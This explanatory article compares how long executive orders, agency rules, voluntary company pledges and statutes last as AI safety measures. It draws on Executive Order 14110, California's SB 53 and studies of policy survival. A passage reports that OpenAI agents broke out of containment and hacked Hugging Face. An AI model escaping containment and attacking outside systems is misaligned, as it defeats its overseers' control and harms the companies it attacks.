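# Durability of executive orders, voluntary pledges and statutes as AI safety instruments

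## The instruments and how each can be undone

Governments and companies can commit to a policy in several legal forms, which differ in how much agreement they need at the start and how easily someone can undo them later. These differences have mattered in AI policy since 2023. Since then, people worried about severe harm from advanced AI, such as large-scale cyberattacks or systems that escape human control, have sought and sometimes obtained a presidential order, public promises from AI companies, and laws in American states and the European Union. Durability is how long such a measure stays in force with its main content intact.

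President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among the Biden orders and memoranda revoked that day, which Trump numbered at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, has not been repealed. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the country's first safety law for such models.

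The contrast is weaker than it looks, because SB 53 was only 432 days old on December 5, 2026, 16 days short of how long the order lasted. The order also came under a president of the other party, while the governor who signed SB 53 is still in office. Legal form may explain the two outcomes, or SB 53 may have survived because nobody who wanted to end it has yet had the power to do so.

Four instruments cover the measures at issue:

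| Instrument | Who must agree to adopt it | Who can end it | Fastest way to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | The president or a successor; a court; Congress, in some cases | A new order, the same day |
| Agency rule | An agency with power from a statute, normally after public comment | The agency; a court; Congress and the president together | A resolution of Congress, within weeks or months |
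| Voluntary pledge | The company | The company | An announcement or an edited web page, the same day |
| Statute | Both houses of a legislature (usually) and the president or governor, unless the legislature overrides a veto | A later legislature; a court; a higher level of government | A new law or a court injunction, at no fixed speed |

### Executive orders

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. It can have the force of law, but only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president the power it uses. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, describes the usual process. An agency or the White House writes a draft. The Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates policy for the president, circulates it to the agencies concerned, often for three rounds of comment. Justice Department lawyers check its legality,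 and the president signs it. President Kennedy set out the core of this procedure in a 1962 executive order, but a president who skips it faces no legal penalty. Thrower, in *Trump's executive orders can make change*, stresses that bargaining among agencies takes time, so presidents act less independently in issuing orders than is commonly thought. Still, nobody outside the executive branch has to consent to an order.

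A president can repeal an executive order with one signature, without the consent of anyone outside the executive branch. An order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, so successors must "repeal or live with" it, in the words of a counselor to George W. Bush quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that made most federal contractors post notices telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009, each within four weeks of taking office.

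Congress can cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, but it seldom does, because a president who dislikes the order can revoke it alone and a president who likes it can veto the bill. Congress can also write an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of orders on sanctions against Russia. A president who wants to lift those sanctions now has to follow the procedure in the statute. Writing an order into statute is the one reliable way to make its terms survive a successor who opposes them, but it requires broad agreement, which a president doesn't need to issue an order.

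### Agency rules and the Congressional Review Act

An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency makes under authority granted by a statute. Before issuing a rule, the agency normally publishes a draft and takes public comments, a process called notice and comment. Repealing the rule normally requires the same process, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act, treats repeal as rulemaking. This can take a year or more, and opponents can challenge the repeal in court.

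Congress has a quicker method. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets it cancel a rule through a "joint resolution of disapproval". The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The agency sends the finished rule to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The rule cannot take effect before this.
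2. A member of either house introduces a resolution, in wording that the act prescribes, within 60 days. The count includes weekends and leaves out only adjournments of more than three days.
3. If a Senate committee sits on the resolution, 30 senators can force it out by petition once 20 calendar days have passed since Congress received the rule and the government published it.
4. The Senate debates for at most ten hours, without amendments, and decides by simple majority. This fast track stays open for 60 days of Senate session. The House has no equivalent and acts under its usual rules.
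5. The president signs the resolution, or Congress overrides a veto. The rule loses its force at once, and the law treats it as though it had never taken effect.

The act gets its strength from step 4. Opponents can filibuster an ordinary bill, blocking a vote until 60 of the 100 senators agree to proceed. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) notes that they can't do this to a disapproval resolution. The act also bars the agency from issuing a rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new statute authorizes it. Nobody has defined that phrase, and most courts that have considered the matter refuse to hear statutory disputes under the act, so an agency that loses a rule this way can't be sure what it may write next.

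If Congress ends its session before the 60 days run out, the whole period starts again in the next session. The next Congress and president can therefore overturn a rule that an agency finishes in the last months of a presidency. Congress has overturned 43 rules under the act: 1 in 2001–2002, 16 in 2017–2018, 3 in 2021–2022 and 23 from January 2025 to October 2026. Each of those periods began with a change of party in the White House, because presidents rarely sign resolutions that overturn their own agencies' rules.

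The act does not cover presidential actions, so it did not apply to the 2023 order itself. It would have applied to a binding rule that an agency wrote to carry out the order, and possibly to guidance documents, because it defines "rule" broadly.

### Voluntary pledges

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. One important kind is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company's leaders can adopt, rewrite or drop a pledge without outside approval or notice. The expected reaction of customers, employees, investors and governments discourages them from weakening or dropping it.

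A legislature can require by law what companies had pledged to do voluntarily. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents, but it lets them decide much of what the frameworks contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check what they claim.

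### Statutes

A statute needs more agreement than an executive order or a voluntary pledge. In 2024, California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The state later enacted SB 53, which is narrower and less strict. The same hurdles make a statute hard to repeal. An ordinary bill to repeal a federal statute must pass both houses of Congress, and a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto can block it.

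Some statutes, though, are easier to undo than others. Colorado enacted a broad AI act in 2024, and on May 14, 2026 its governor signed an ordinary bill replacing it with a law built mainly on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If a statute has no strong coalition behind it, a legislature that no longer supports it can undo it nearly as fast as an executive order can be revoked.

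### Courts, preemption, money and non-enforcement

Opponents who cannot repeal a measure can challenge it in court. A court can strike down an executive order that exceeds the president's powers, a rule that exceeds the agency's powers, or a statute that conflicts with the Constitution. It can also strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law. Thrower finds that courts overturn executive orders infrequently.

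State AI laws have faced this route since December 2025, when Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to sue over them. The attorney general wrote to all department staff about it the next month, in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the Commerce Department identifies a state law and refers it to the Justice Department, which sues and must then meet a demanding standard to get an injunction from a judge. The firm expected the process to be slow. In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI act, and the Justice Department joined the case with a suit of its own. Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled on either suit. The timing alone can't show how much the suits influenced the change,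 but a lawsuit can put pressure on a legislature before it reaches judgment.

Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that Congress can preempt some state AI laws by statute and that the president generally cannot do so alone. As of late November 2026, the main federal attempts were the president's order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of them a statute. The effect of any future statute on state laws will depend heavily on its wording. "Floor preemption" would displace only state rules weaker than the federal law, while a ceiling would displace stronger ones as well.

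Congress can block an executive order without repealing it by denying it funds. A 1943 order by Franklin Roosevelt provided for a legal examining unit in the civil service, and Richards lists twelve spending laws between 1997 and 2009 in which Congress barred the use of funds to set one up. The federal government can also use funding to discourage state laws. Trump's December 2025 order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant.

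Non-enforcement requires even less, because officials only have to decline to apply a measure. They may not announce it, which makes non-enforcement hard to date and easy to miss. For example, FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law* mentions that Colorado's attorney general reportedly agreed to a suspension before the 2024 act was due to take effect, though this account is secondhand.

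### Reversal, dilution and survival

Reversal is the formal repeal, revocation or withdrawal of a measure. Dilution means that the measure stays in place while someone narrows its duties, postpones them or leaves them unenforced. A measure survives if its main duties are still in force and officials still apply them. Colorado's change to its AI law can be classified as either reversal or dilution. The 2024 text is gone, but the state still has an AI law, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements." Either label is acceptable as long as the lost duties are counted as lost.

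An order's text and the function it served can also end at different times. Trump's revocation ended the 2023 order at once, but it did not by itself cancel what agencies had done under it. Under a separate clause, two White House officials were to review those actions and "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate, so part of the order's work could remain in effect. In an older example, economic review of federal regulations continued even as presidents replaced the orders governing it. Reagan revoked Carter's order and wrote a stricter one, and Clinton's later order kept many of its basic features. Roosevelt's legal examining unit is the opposite case, in which the function ended but the text remained.

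Durability is separate from effectiveness, which is whether a measure reduces risk. A law requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents could stand for fifty years and make nobody safer if no official ever asked for a report or fined anyone for withholding one. Something close to this can happen when a statute depends on a rule to carry it out. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* discusses a charge on methane emissions that Congress created by statute in 2022. In 2025 Congress struck down the rule for carrying out the charge but left the statute in place.

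A law can also remain in force, have willing enforcers and still fail to cover the event its supporters had in mind. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that AI agents from OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and an earlier California bill, argued that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

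### Which measures the comparison covers

The comparison covers measures that a government or company adopted from 2023 on and that AI safety advocates, the researchers and groups who press for action on severe AI risks, sought or backed. These are the 2023 executive order, the companies' pledges and safety frameworks, the EU's AI Act, and the frontier AI laws of three states, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies as California, New York and Illinois. How much credit advocates deserve for them is disputed, but this does not affect how long each measure lasted.

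Colorado's 2024 act is a borderline case under this rule because it dealt with discrimination by algorithms in areas such as lending and hiring rather than with catastrophe. It belongs in the comparison because it put duties on AI developers that the state rewrote before they took effect. Environmental and financial regulation provide a longer record that spans several changes of government.

This comparison excludes SB 1047 because the bill never became law and so has no lifespan to measure. Leaving it out biases the comparison somewhat, since the vetoed bill was stricter than SB 53, the California law that took its place. If SB 53 lasts, part of the reason may be that its strongest opponents had already won what they most wanted.

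## How often orders, programmes and laws are undone

None of the AI measures is four years old yet, so their record is too short to show how long each kind tends to last. Political scientists and economists have tracked much older policies: thousands of executive orders, hundreds of federal agencies, about 2,000 federal programs and more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected.

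Much of this work estimates a hazard rate, the chance that a measure in force at the start of a given period will be undone during that period. If the hazard were a constant *h* per year, a share (1 − *h*)^*t* of measures would survive for *t* years, but real hazards rise and fall, often with elections.

### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied presidents' revocation of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. The paper uses survival analysis, which follows each order from its signing until a president revokes it or the data end. An order still in force in 2013 is recorded as having lasted at least until then.

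Thrower theorizes that presidents revoke the orders they most disagree with. An order should therefore be more likely to be revoked when the sitting president is ideologically far from the one who signed it, and less likely if the signer faced a Congress controlled by the other party, because such orders tend to be more moderate. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributes the longer life of orders made under this kind of conflict to their higher quality and wider consensus.

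The manuscript *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents revoked 972 (32.9 percent) of the 2,951 non-ceremonial orders issued between 1955 and 2013, and substantively amended 330. The average chance of revocation in any one year was 1.1 percent. If that rate were constant, about 4 percent of orders would be revoked in a four-year term, and half would still be in force after 63 years.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked Thrower's data and extended them to nearly 6,500 orders, up to January 2021. They found that the original data attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president because the data did not adjust for presidents who took over partway through a year. The original data also lacked 20 revocations that the official tables now list, probably because the government has since revised the tables.

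Correcting the errors made little difference to Thrower's results, but changing the control variables (background factors such as inflation, war or the time left in a president's term) made a large one. By adding or dropping these variables, Lowande and Poznansky could make the estimated effect of divided government positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The finding that held up best was that an order is at greater risk when the sitting president disagrees with the president who signed it.

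In a simpler analysis, the average chance that a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term was 11 percent. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher for orders signed when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Over the whole period, 74 percent of orders were never revoked.

An 11 percent chance of revocation in one term is well above the 4 percent that a constant yearly rate would give. The risk may be highest in the first years after the term in which an order was issued, though the two datasets cover different periods and count revocations slightly differently.

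In a single 1986 order, Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier orders, which the White House described as "obsolete or inactive". They account for about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Leaving them out would cut the share of orders that presidents ever revoked from about a quarter to about a fifth. It would affect the next-term rate less, because that rate excludes revocations made decades later.

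### Outcomes that a new signature cannot reverse

Revoking an order changes the government's instructions from that day on, but it doesn't necessarily undo what the order has already done. Lowande and Poznansky build their theory on this difference, calling an outcome immutable if reversing it is impractical or far more burdensome than leaving it in place. A successor gains less by revoking an order that has already produced such an outcome, so the order is more likely to remain in force.

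Their clearest example is military surplus. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered police forces to return certain equipment they had received from the military, including tracked armored vehicles, bayonets and grenade launchers. Every affected police agency did so within six months. The Defense Department had little use for the equipment and scrapped most of it. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up the old vehicles in target practice. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received.

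To test the theory on thousands of orders, Lowande and Poznansky looked for three functions:

- releasing assets or people that the government can't recover, as when it sells land or declassifies documents;
- physically moving or altering property, as in military construction;
- designating assets or people for a particular purpose, such as setting aside public land for wildlife or deploying troops.

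About 41 percent of orders did at least one of these things. Presidents eventually revoked 21 percent of those orders, compared with 30 percent of the rest. After allowing for political circumstances, orders with immutable outcomes were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term.

A change of party in the White House also seemed to matter less for these orders, as the theory predicts, but the difference from other orders was too statistically uncertain to confirm that prediction.

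The coding is rough. Software classified 63 percent of the orders from phrases in their titles alone, and the authors assumed that agencies had carried out each order. The third category is also broad and includes, for example, pay raises and land that the government later put to another use. But when the two authors independently coded a sample of 200 orders by hand, they agreed on about 89 percent.

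Immutability differs from policy feedback, in which a policy creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. A policy can have either effect without the other. Lowande and Poznansky illustrate the difference with an order that opens federal waters to oil drilling. Energy companies invest in the leases and lobby to keep them, which is policy feedback. The oil they extract is the immutable effect, because no later order can put it back.

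Until the early 1950s, most executive orders directly disposed of government assets or personnel, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has. Most now start a policymaking process or change how the executive branch manages itself. Lowande and Poznansky classify an order that sets up a task force or asks for recommendations as reversible, even if it eventually leads to something permanent.

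### Programs and agencies

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked 2,059 federal programs and found that they were far from permanent. A program was at greater risk when the party balance in Congress had shifted since its creation. Congress creates many programs and agencies by statute, which should protect them better than an executive order would because statutes are harder to repeal, but their original supporters can still lose office.

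*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) studied 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. It reports that 62 percent no longer existed by the end of 1997, although its count of 251 terminations works out at 59 percent. Both figures contradict the old belief that government agencies almost never end.

That belief had rested partly on a 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman, who found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended. His sample left out agencies that were created after 1923 and ended before 1973, so it overrepresented survivors and almost guaranteed a low termination rate.

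Lewis also measured how much politics and legal form changed the hazard:

- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.
- A president from a different party than the one in office at an agency's creation raised the hazard by about 67 percent.
- The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress.

The first of these is the most direct evidence on legal form, because Lewis compared agencies created by statute with agencies created by executive action in the same dataset and over the same years. But politicians may choose a statute when an agency already has broad support, and that support could protect the agency whatever its legal basis. Lewis controlled for whether an agency had its own line in the budget and whether it was meant to be temporary, but not directly for how popular it was.

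Abolishing an agency rarely ends its work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis counts this as a termination. The Bureau of Mines, which closed the same year and lost most of its functions as well as its name, also counts as one.

### Close referendums

A difficulty with all these studies is that popular policies tend both to pass and to last. A law's survival for 50 years therefore doesn't show that passing it made any difference, because the public might have demanded the same law a few years later anyway.

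The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to separate the effect of passing a policy from the effect of its popularity. He collected more than 800 US state policies that went to a referendum after 1900 and finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. He then checked whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force in later decades.

The method is a regression discontinuity design. A proposal that won 50.3 percent of the vote and one that won 49.7 percent were about equally popular, and a small change in turnout could have switched the results, yet only the first became law. With enough such pairs, average popularity should be nearly the same just above and just below the threshold. A jump there in the share of policies in force decades later therefore estimates the effect of passage itself.

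*Zach Freitas-Groff*, Stanford IRISS's profile of his dissertation research, reports that proposals that narrowly won were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force after 20 years than those that narrowly lost. The gap was just as wide after 40 years and after 100, when just under 80 percent of the narrow winners and just under 40 percent of the narrow losers were in force.

The 40 percent figure for failed policies shows that defeated campaigners come back. Many of these policies passed within the first few years or decades, and the pace then slowed. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found the same persistence in local votes on land conservation. Places where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, on average, than places where one barely passed.

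Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to fading public attention. A referendum happens when interest in an issue is unusually high. Afterward, interest returns to normal and few people care enough to campaign for a change, whichever way the vote went. Policy feedback did not explain the persistence in this sample, as he did not find that voters changed their minds in response to a policy or that policies built support over time.

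Some charitable funders have assumed that a successful campaign brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff estimates that the average policy is in force for at least 100 more years if it passes than if it doesn't. He adds that a policy can stop mattering much sooner if a technology such as transformative AI overtakes it.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line these numbers up and read off which instrument lasts longest.

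| Study | What it follows | What counts as an ending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Between Two Fires* | 2,951 executive orders, 1955–2013 | Revocation of the whole order | 32.9% revoked; 1.1% a year |
| Lowande and Poznansky | Nearly 6,500 executive orders, 1937–2021 | Formal revocation | 26% revoked; 11% in the next term |
| Lewis | 426 federal agencies, 1946–1997 | Abolition, or a new name, location and function | 59% ended by 1997 |
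| Freitas-Groff | More than 800 state policies in close votes since 1900 | No version of the policy in force | Gap of over 40 points between narrow winners and losers |

These figures make agencies look much more fragile than executive orders, even though a president can revoke an order in a day and closing an agency often takes an act of Congress. The main reason is that an agency needs money every year, while an order that has finished its work can be left in place at no cost. Most of the orders in Reagan's mass revocation had stopped having any effect long before he revoked them.

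An order can also be in force without having much effect. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, a study of 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004, found that agencies varied in how far they responded. They responded more to specific instructions, and more when they had the capacity to comply. Agencies with more independence from the president were less responsive to orders that the White House had drafted without them. A count of revocations measures neither weak compliance nor dilution.

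Many executive orders are routine. They delegate a reporting task, change a pay schedule or add members to a committee, and successors have little reason to undo them, which lowers the average revocation rate. But this is only part of why orders survive. Among 3,512 orders that other scholars had rated for significance, those with immutable outcomes tended to be more significant, yet presidents revoked them less often.

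Freitas-Groff's gap comes from close referendums, so it applies to policies that could easily have passed or failed. Passing a policy with wide support changes less, because it would probably pass eventually even if it lost the first time. In his simulations, the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 percent support. He also found signs that policies persisted less where politicians had more room to bargain. In a smaller sample from Congress, bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form.

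### Why a prominent AI order should do worse than average

Lowande and Poznansky estimate that an average order inherited by a president of the other party has at most about a 16 percent chance of being revoked in that term. The 2023 AI order was inherited by such a president, who revoked it on his first day. This single case doesn't disprove the estimate, and the order differed from the average in several ways that these studies link to shorter-lived orders.

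The AI order's prominence may have made it more vulnerable. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less if they received more news coverage before the vote or directly affected more people. The effect was not dramatic, and it is only indirect evidence about repeal, because the gap between policies that passed and those that failed can also shrink when supporters eventually pass the failed ones. *Between Two Fires* offers more direct evidence that presidents were more likely to revoke or amend orders that were prominent in the news or in public concern. Complex orders were also more vulnerable, and the AI order was long.

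It was also easy to reverse in Lowande and Poznansky's sense. Much of it required agencies to write guidance, produce reports or collect information from companies. These tasks need continued effort from officials, and a new president can tell them to stop.

The politics of 2025 also worked against the order. The presidency had changed party, and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. *Between Two Fires* estimates that the odds of revocation are 86 percent lower when the president's opponents control Congress, though Lowande and Poznansky found similar models unstable, which is a reason to distrust the exact figure. But Republicans already held the House when Joe Biden signed the order in 2023, which should have helped it survive, since according to Thrower orders issued under divided government last longer.

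The averages may also be out of date. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. In January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one day. The earlier counts leave out memoranda, but that alone probably does not explain so large an increase. The datasets on executive orders all end by mid-2021, so their hazard rates probably understate the risk to a partisan order today.

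Prominence should make AI statutes less durable as well. Lewis's result suggests that a law like California's SB 53 is more likely to last than an executive order, but Freitas-Groff's 40-point gap probably overstates its prospects. The gap depends on people losing interest after the vote, and interest in AI has kept growing.

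## The 2023 executive order on AI and what outlived its repeal

Executive Order 14110 mostly assigned work to the federal government itself. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. Only a small part of the order put duties on companies, and that part was the most directly relevant to catastrophic risk. After the revocation, officials had to decide separately what to do with each thing agencies had created under the order, and they did not treat them all the same way.

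### What the order required of companies

The order's main duty, in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order listed three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using those abilities.

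The order told the Secretary of Commerce to make these companies report, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or flawed behavior, and what the company had done in response.

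Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

A test based on dangerous abilities is awkward to apply during training because it is hard to know what a model can do before it exists. The order set a simpler test to use until Commerce wrote its own. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. It also covered any computing cluster that sat in one data center, had fast internal networking and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, so they take longer.

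The reporting section only required companies to inform the government. It did not require them to run any particular test, and a company that had done little testing would have had few results to report. It also did not let the government delay or block a release.

The reporting duty got its legal force from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense and collect information from it. The act allowed Biden to demand the reports but did not require him or any later president to do so. The duty was therefore no more durable than the order, despite its statutory basis.

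The order also told Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify their customers' identities. These provisions relied on emergency economic powers and the national emergency that Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. Trump himself had expanded the measures under that emergency in an order of January 19, 2021, his last full day in office.

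### The revocation and the replacement order

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The Federal Register confirms the revoking order's number and its date, January 20, 2025. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", so the revocation came first, although secondary accounts sometimes credit it to this second order.

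The replacement order also called for an AI action plan and directed the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two of its memoranda.

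### Reports and technical guidance

Many of the 100-odd assignments were reports, and agencies had finished many of these by January 2025. In July 2024, for example, a Commerce Department agency published its study of models whose weights anyone can download, and advised the government to monitor their risks but not restrict them for the time being. A published report is a minor example of what Lowande and Poznansky call an immutable outcome, because a later order can't erase what readers have learned from it. But the report's advice isn't binding, so it can still lose its effect.

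The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, produced the two companion guides that section 4.1 of the order called for. One applied NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, and the other covered secure software development for generative AI models. Both guides were voluntary, came out in July 2024, and stayed available after the revocation. The risk framework had a firmer legal basis, because Congress had passed a law on January 1, 2021 that directed NIST to write it. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but did not propose withdrawing it.

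In a third document, NIST addressed severe risks more directly, advising developers on how to keep people from misusing foundation models for things like biological weapons or cyberattacks. It published a second draft in January 2025, the month the order was repealed, but had not finalized the document by then.

### The reporting rule that Commerce did not finish

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun using the Defense Production Act to collect the reports on frontier models. That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Companies above the thresholds would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of relevant work under way or planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions.

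Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump took office. Without the order, no presidential instruction required the department to finish it or to keep collecting reports. Safety advocates had most reason to value this reporting duty, but it was the easiest to end because officials only had to stop working on it.

Even if Commerce had finished the rule in the autumn of 2024, the rule might not have survived. The Congressional Review Act allowed the new Congress to strike down rules that agencies had completed from about August 2024 on. To finish before then, Commerce would have had to draft the rule, take comments and publish the final version less than ten months after the executive order, and it took more than ten months just to propose one. The next administration would also have had to choose to enforce the rule.

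The cloud rules ended similarly. Commerce proposed them in January 2024 and had not completed them a year later. In this case, Trump's revocation left his own 2021 order on the subject in place, so his administration could have continued much of the work.

### The budget office's memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget had issued the two memoranda in 2024. The first, M-24-10, told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of how they used AI, and apply minimum safeguards to uses that could affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards included testing a system before using it and assessing its likely impact. The second, M-24-18, covered how agencies buy AI.

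The office replaced both on April 3, 2025. The new versions put much more weight on adopting AI quickly and merged the two categories of sensitive use into one, called "high-impact". They kept most of the 2024 requirements in a looser form. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers, keep lists of their AI uses, test high-impact systems and assess those systems' effects.

These memoranda were better protected than the rest of the order because laws from 2020 and 2022 direct the budget office to guide agencies on AI, whoever is president. Some of the content also came from Trump, who in December 2020 had ordered agencies to list their uses of AI. The survival of this guidance is good evidence that routine administrative rules with bipartisan support can last, but weak evidence that safety policy can, since the guidance governs how agencies use AI and not what developers build.

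### The American testing institute

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to carry out NIST's part of the work under the 2023 order. The order did not mention such an institute, and no statute established it. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release.

The AI Safety Institute survived the order's repeal, though closure had seemed likely because it had no statute behind it and was set up to serve an order that the new president had campaigned against. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The department narrowed the center's focus to demonstrable national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and gave it the job of assessing foreign AI systems. CAISI remained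 the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models.

CAISI's testing work grew under its new name. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says CAISI already conducts rigorous voluntary evaluations of models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part since 2024, and many of the other leading developers joined in 2026. The think tank cites this testing as an argument against new regulation, saying companies could share important new models with CAISI a few weeks early without a new law.

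Lewis did not count a federal agency as ended when only its name changed. By that standard the institute survived, because it stayed in the Commerce Department and kept testing frontier models under its new name. But it had never been able to require a test, so companies had little reason to want it closed.

### The British institute

The United Kingdom's institute also began without a statute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government started a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the institute after winning the general election in July 2024. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus toward national security and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech.

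Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other, the British one under a center-left government and the American one under a Republican president. Both also kept testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the British institute, the US government and private testers among the groups that tried to break that model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Together they spent thousands of hours on it.

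The British institute shows that such a body can outlast a change of governing party without a statute, although this was an easy test because Labour had not opposed it. The American institute's survival is more informative because its test was harder.

### The January 2025 chip-export rule

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have limited how many advanced AI chips American companies could export to many countries and added the weights of some advanced models to the export-control list. Most of its requirements were to start on May 15, 2025. On May 13 the bureau announced it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", and told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

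Repealing an agency rule normally takes much longer, but Congress exempted export rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act so that the government could respond quickly to security threats. Commerce could therefore adopt and drop the Diffusion Rule quickly, without the usual process.

Repealing the AI Diffusion Rule did not mean that the new administration opposed chip controls. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that officials promised a replacement without giving its form or date. It suggests that the replacement might be a stricter worldwide licensing system or narrower controls on places known for chip smuggling. The repeal also left the government without a category for model weights, which became relevant a year later.

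### The June 2026 order

For its first 16 months, the Trump administration left the testing of frontier models to CAISI's voluntary agreements. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the administration's change of policy to that announcement. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House was ready to sign an order in late May and had invited leading AI executives to the event, but abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2.

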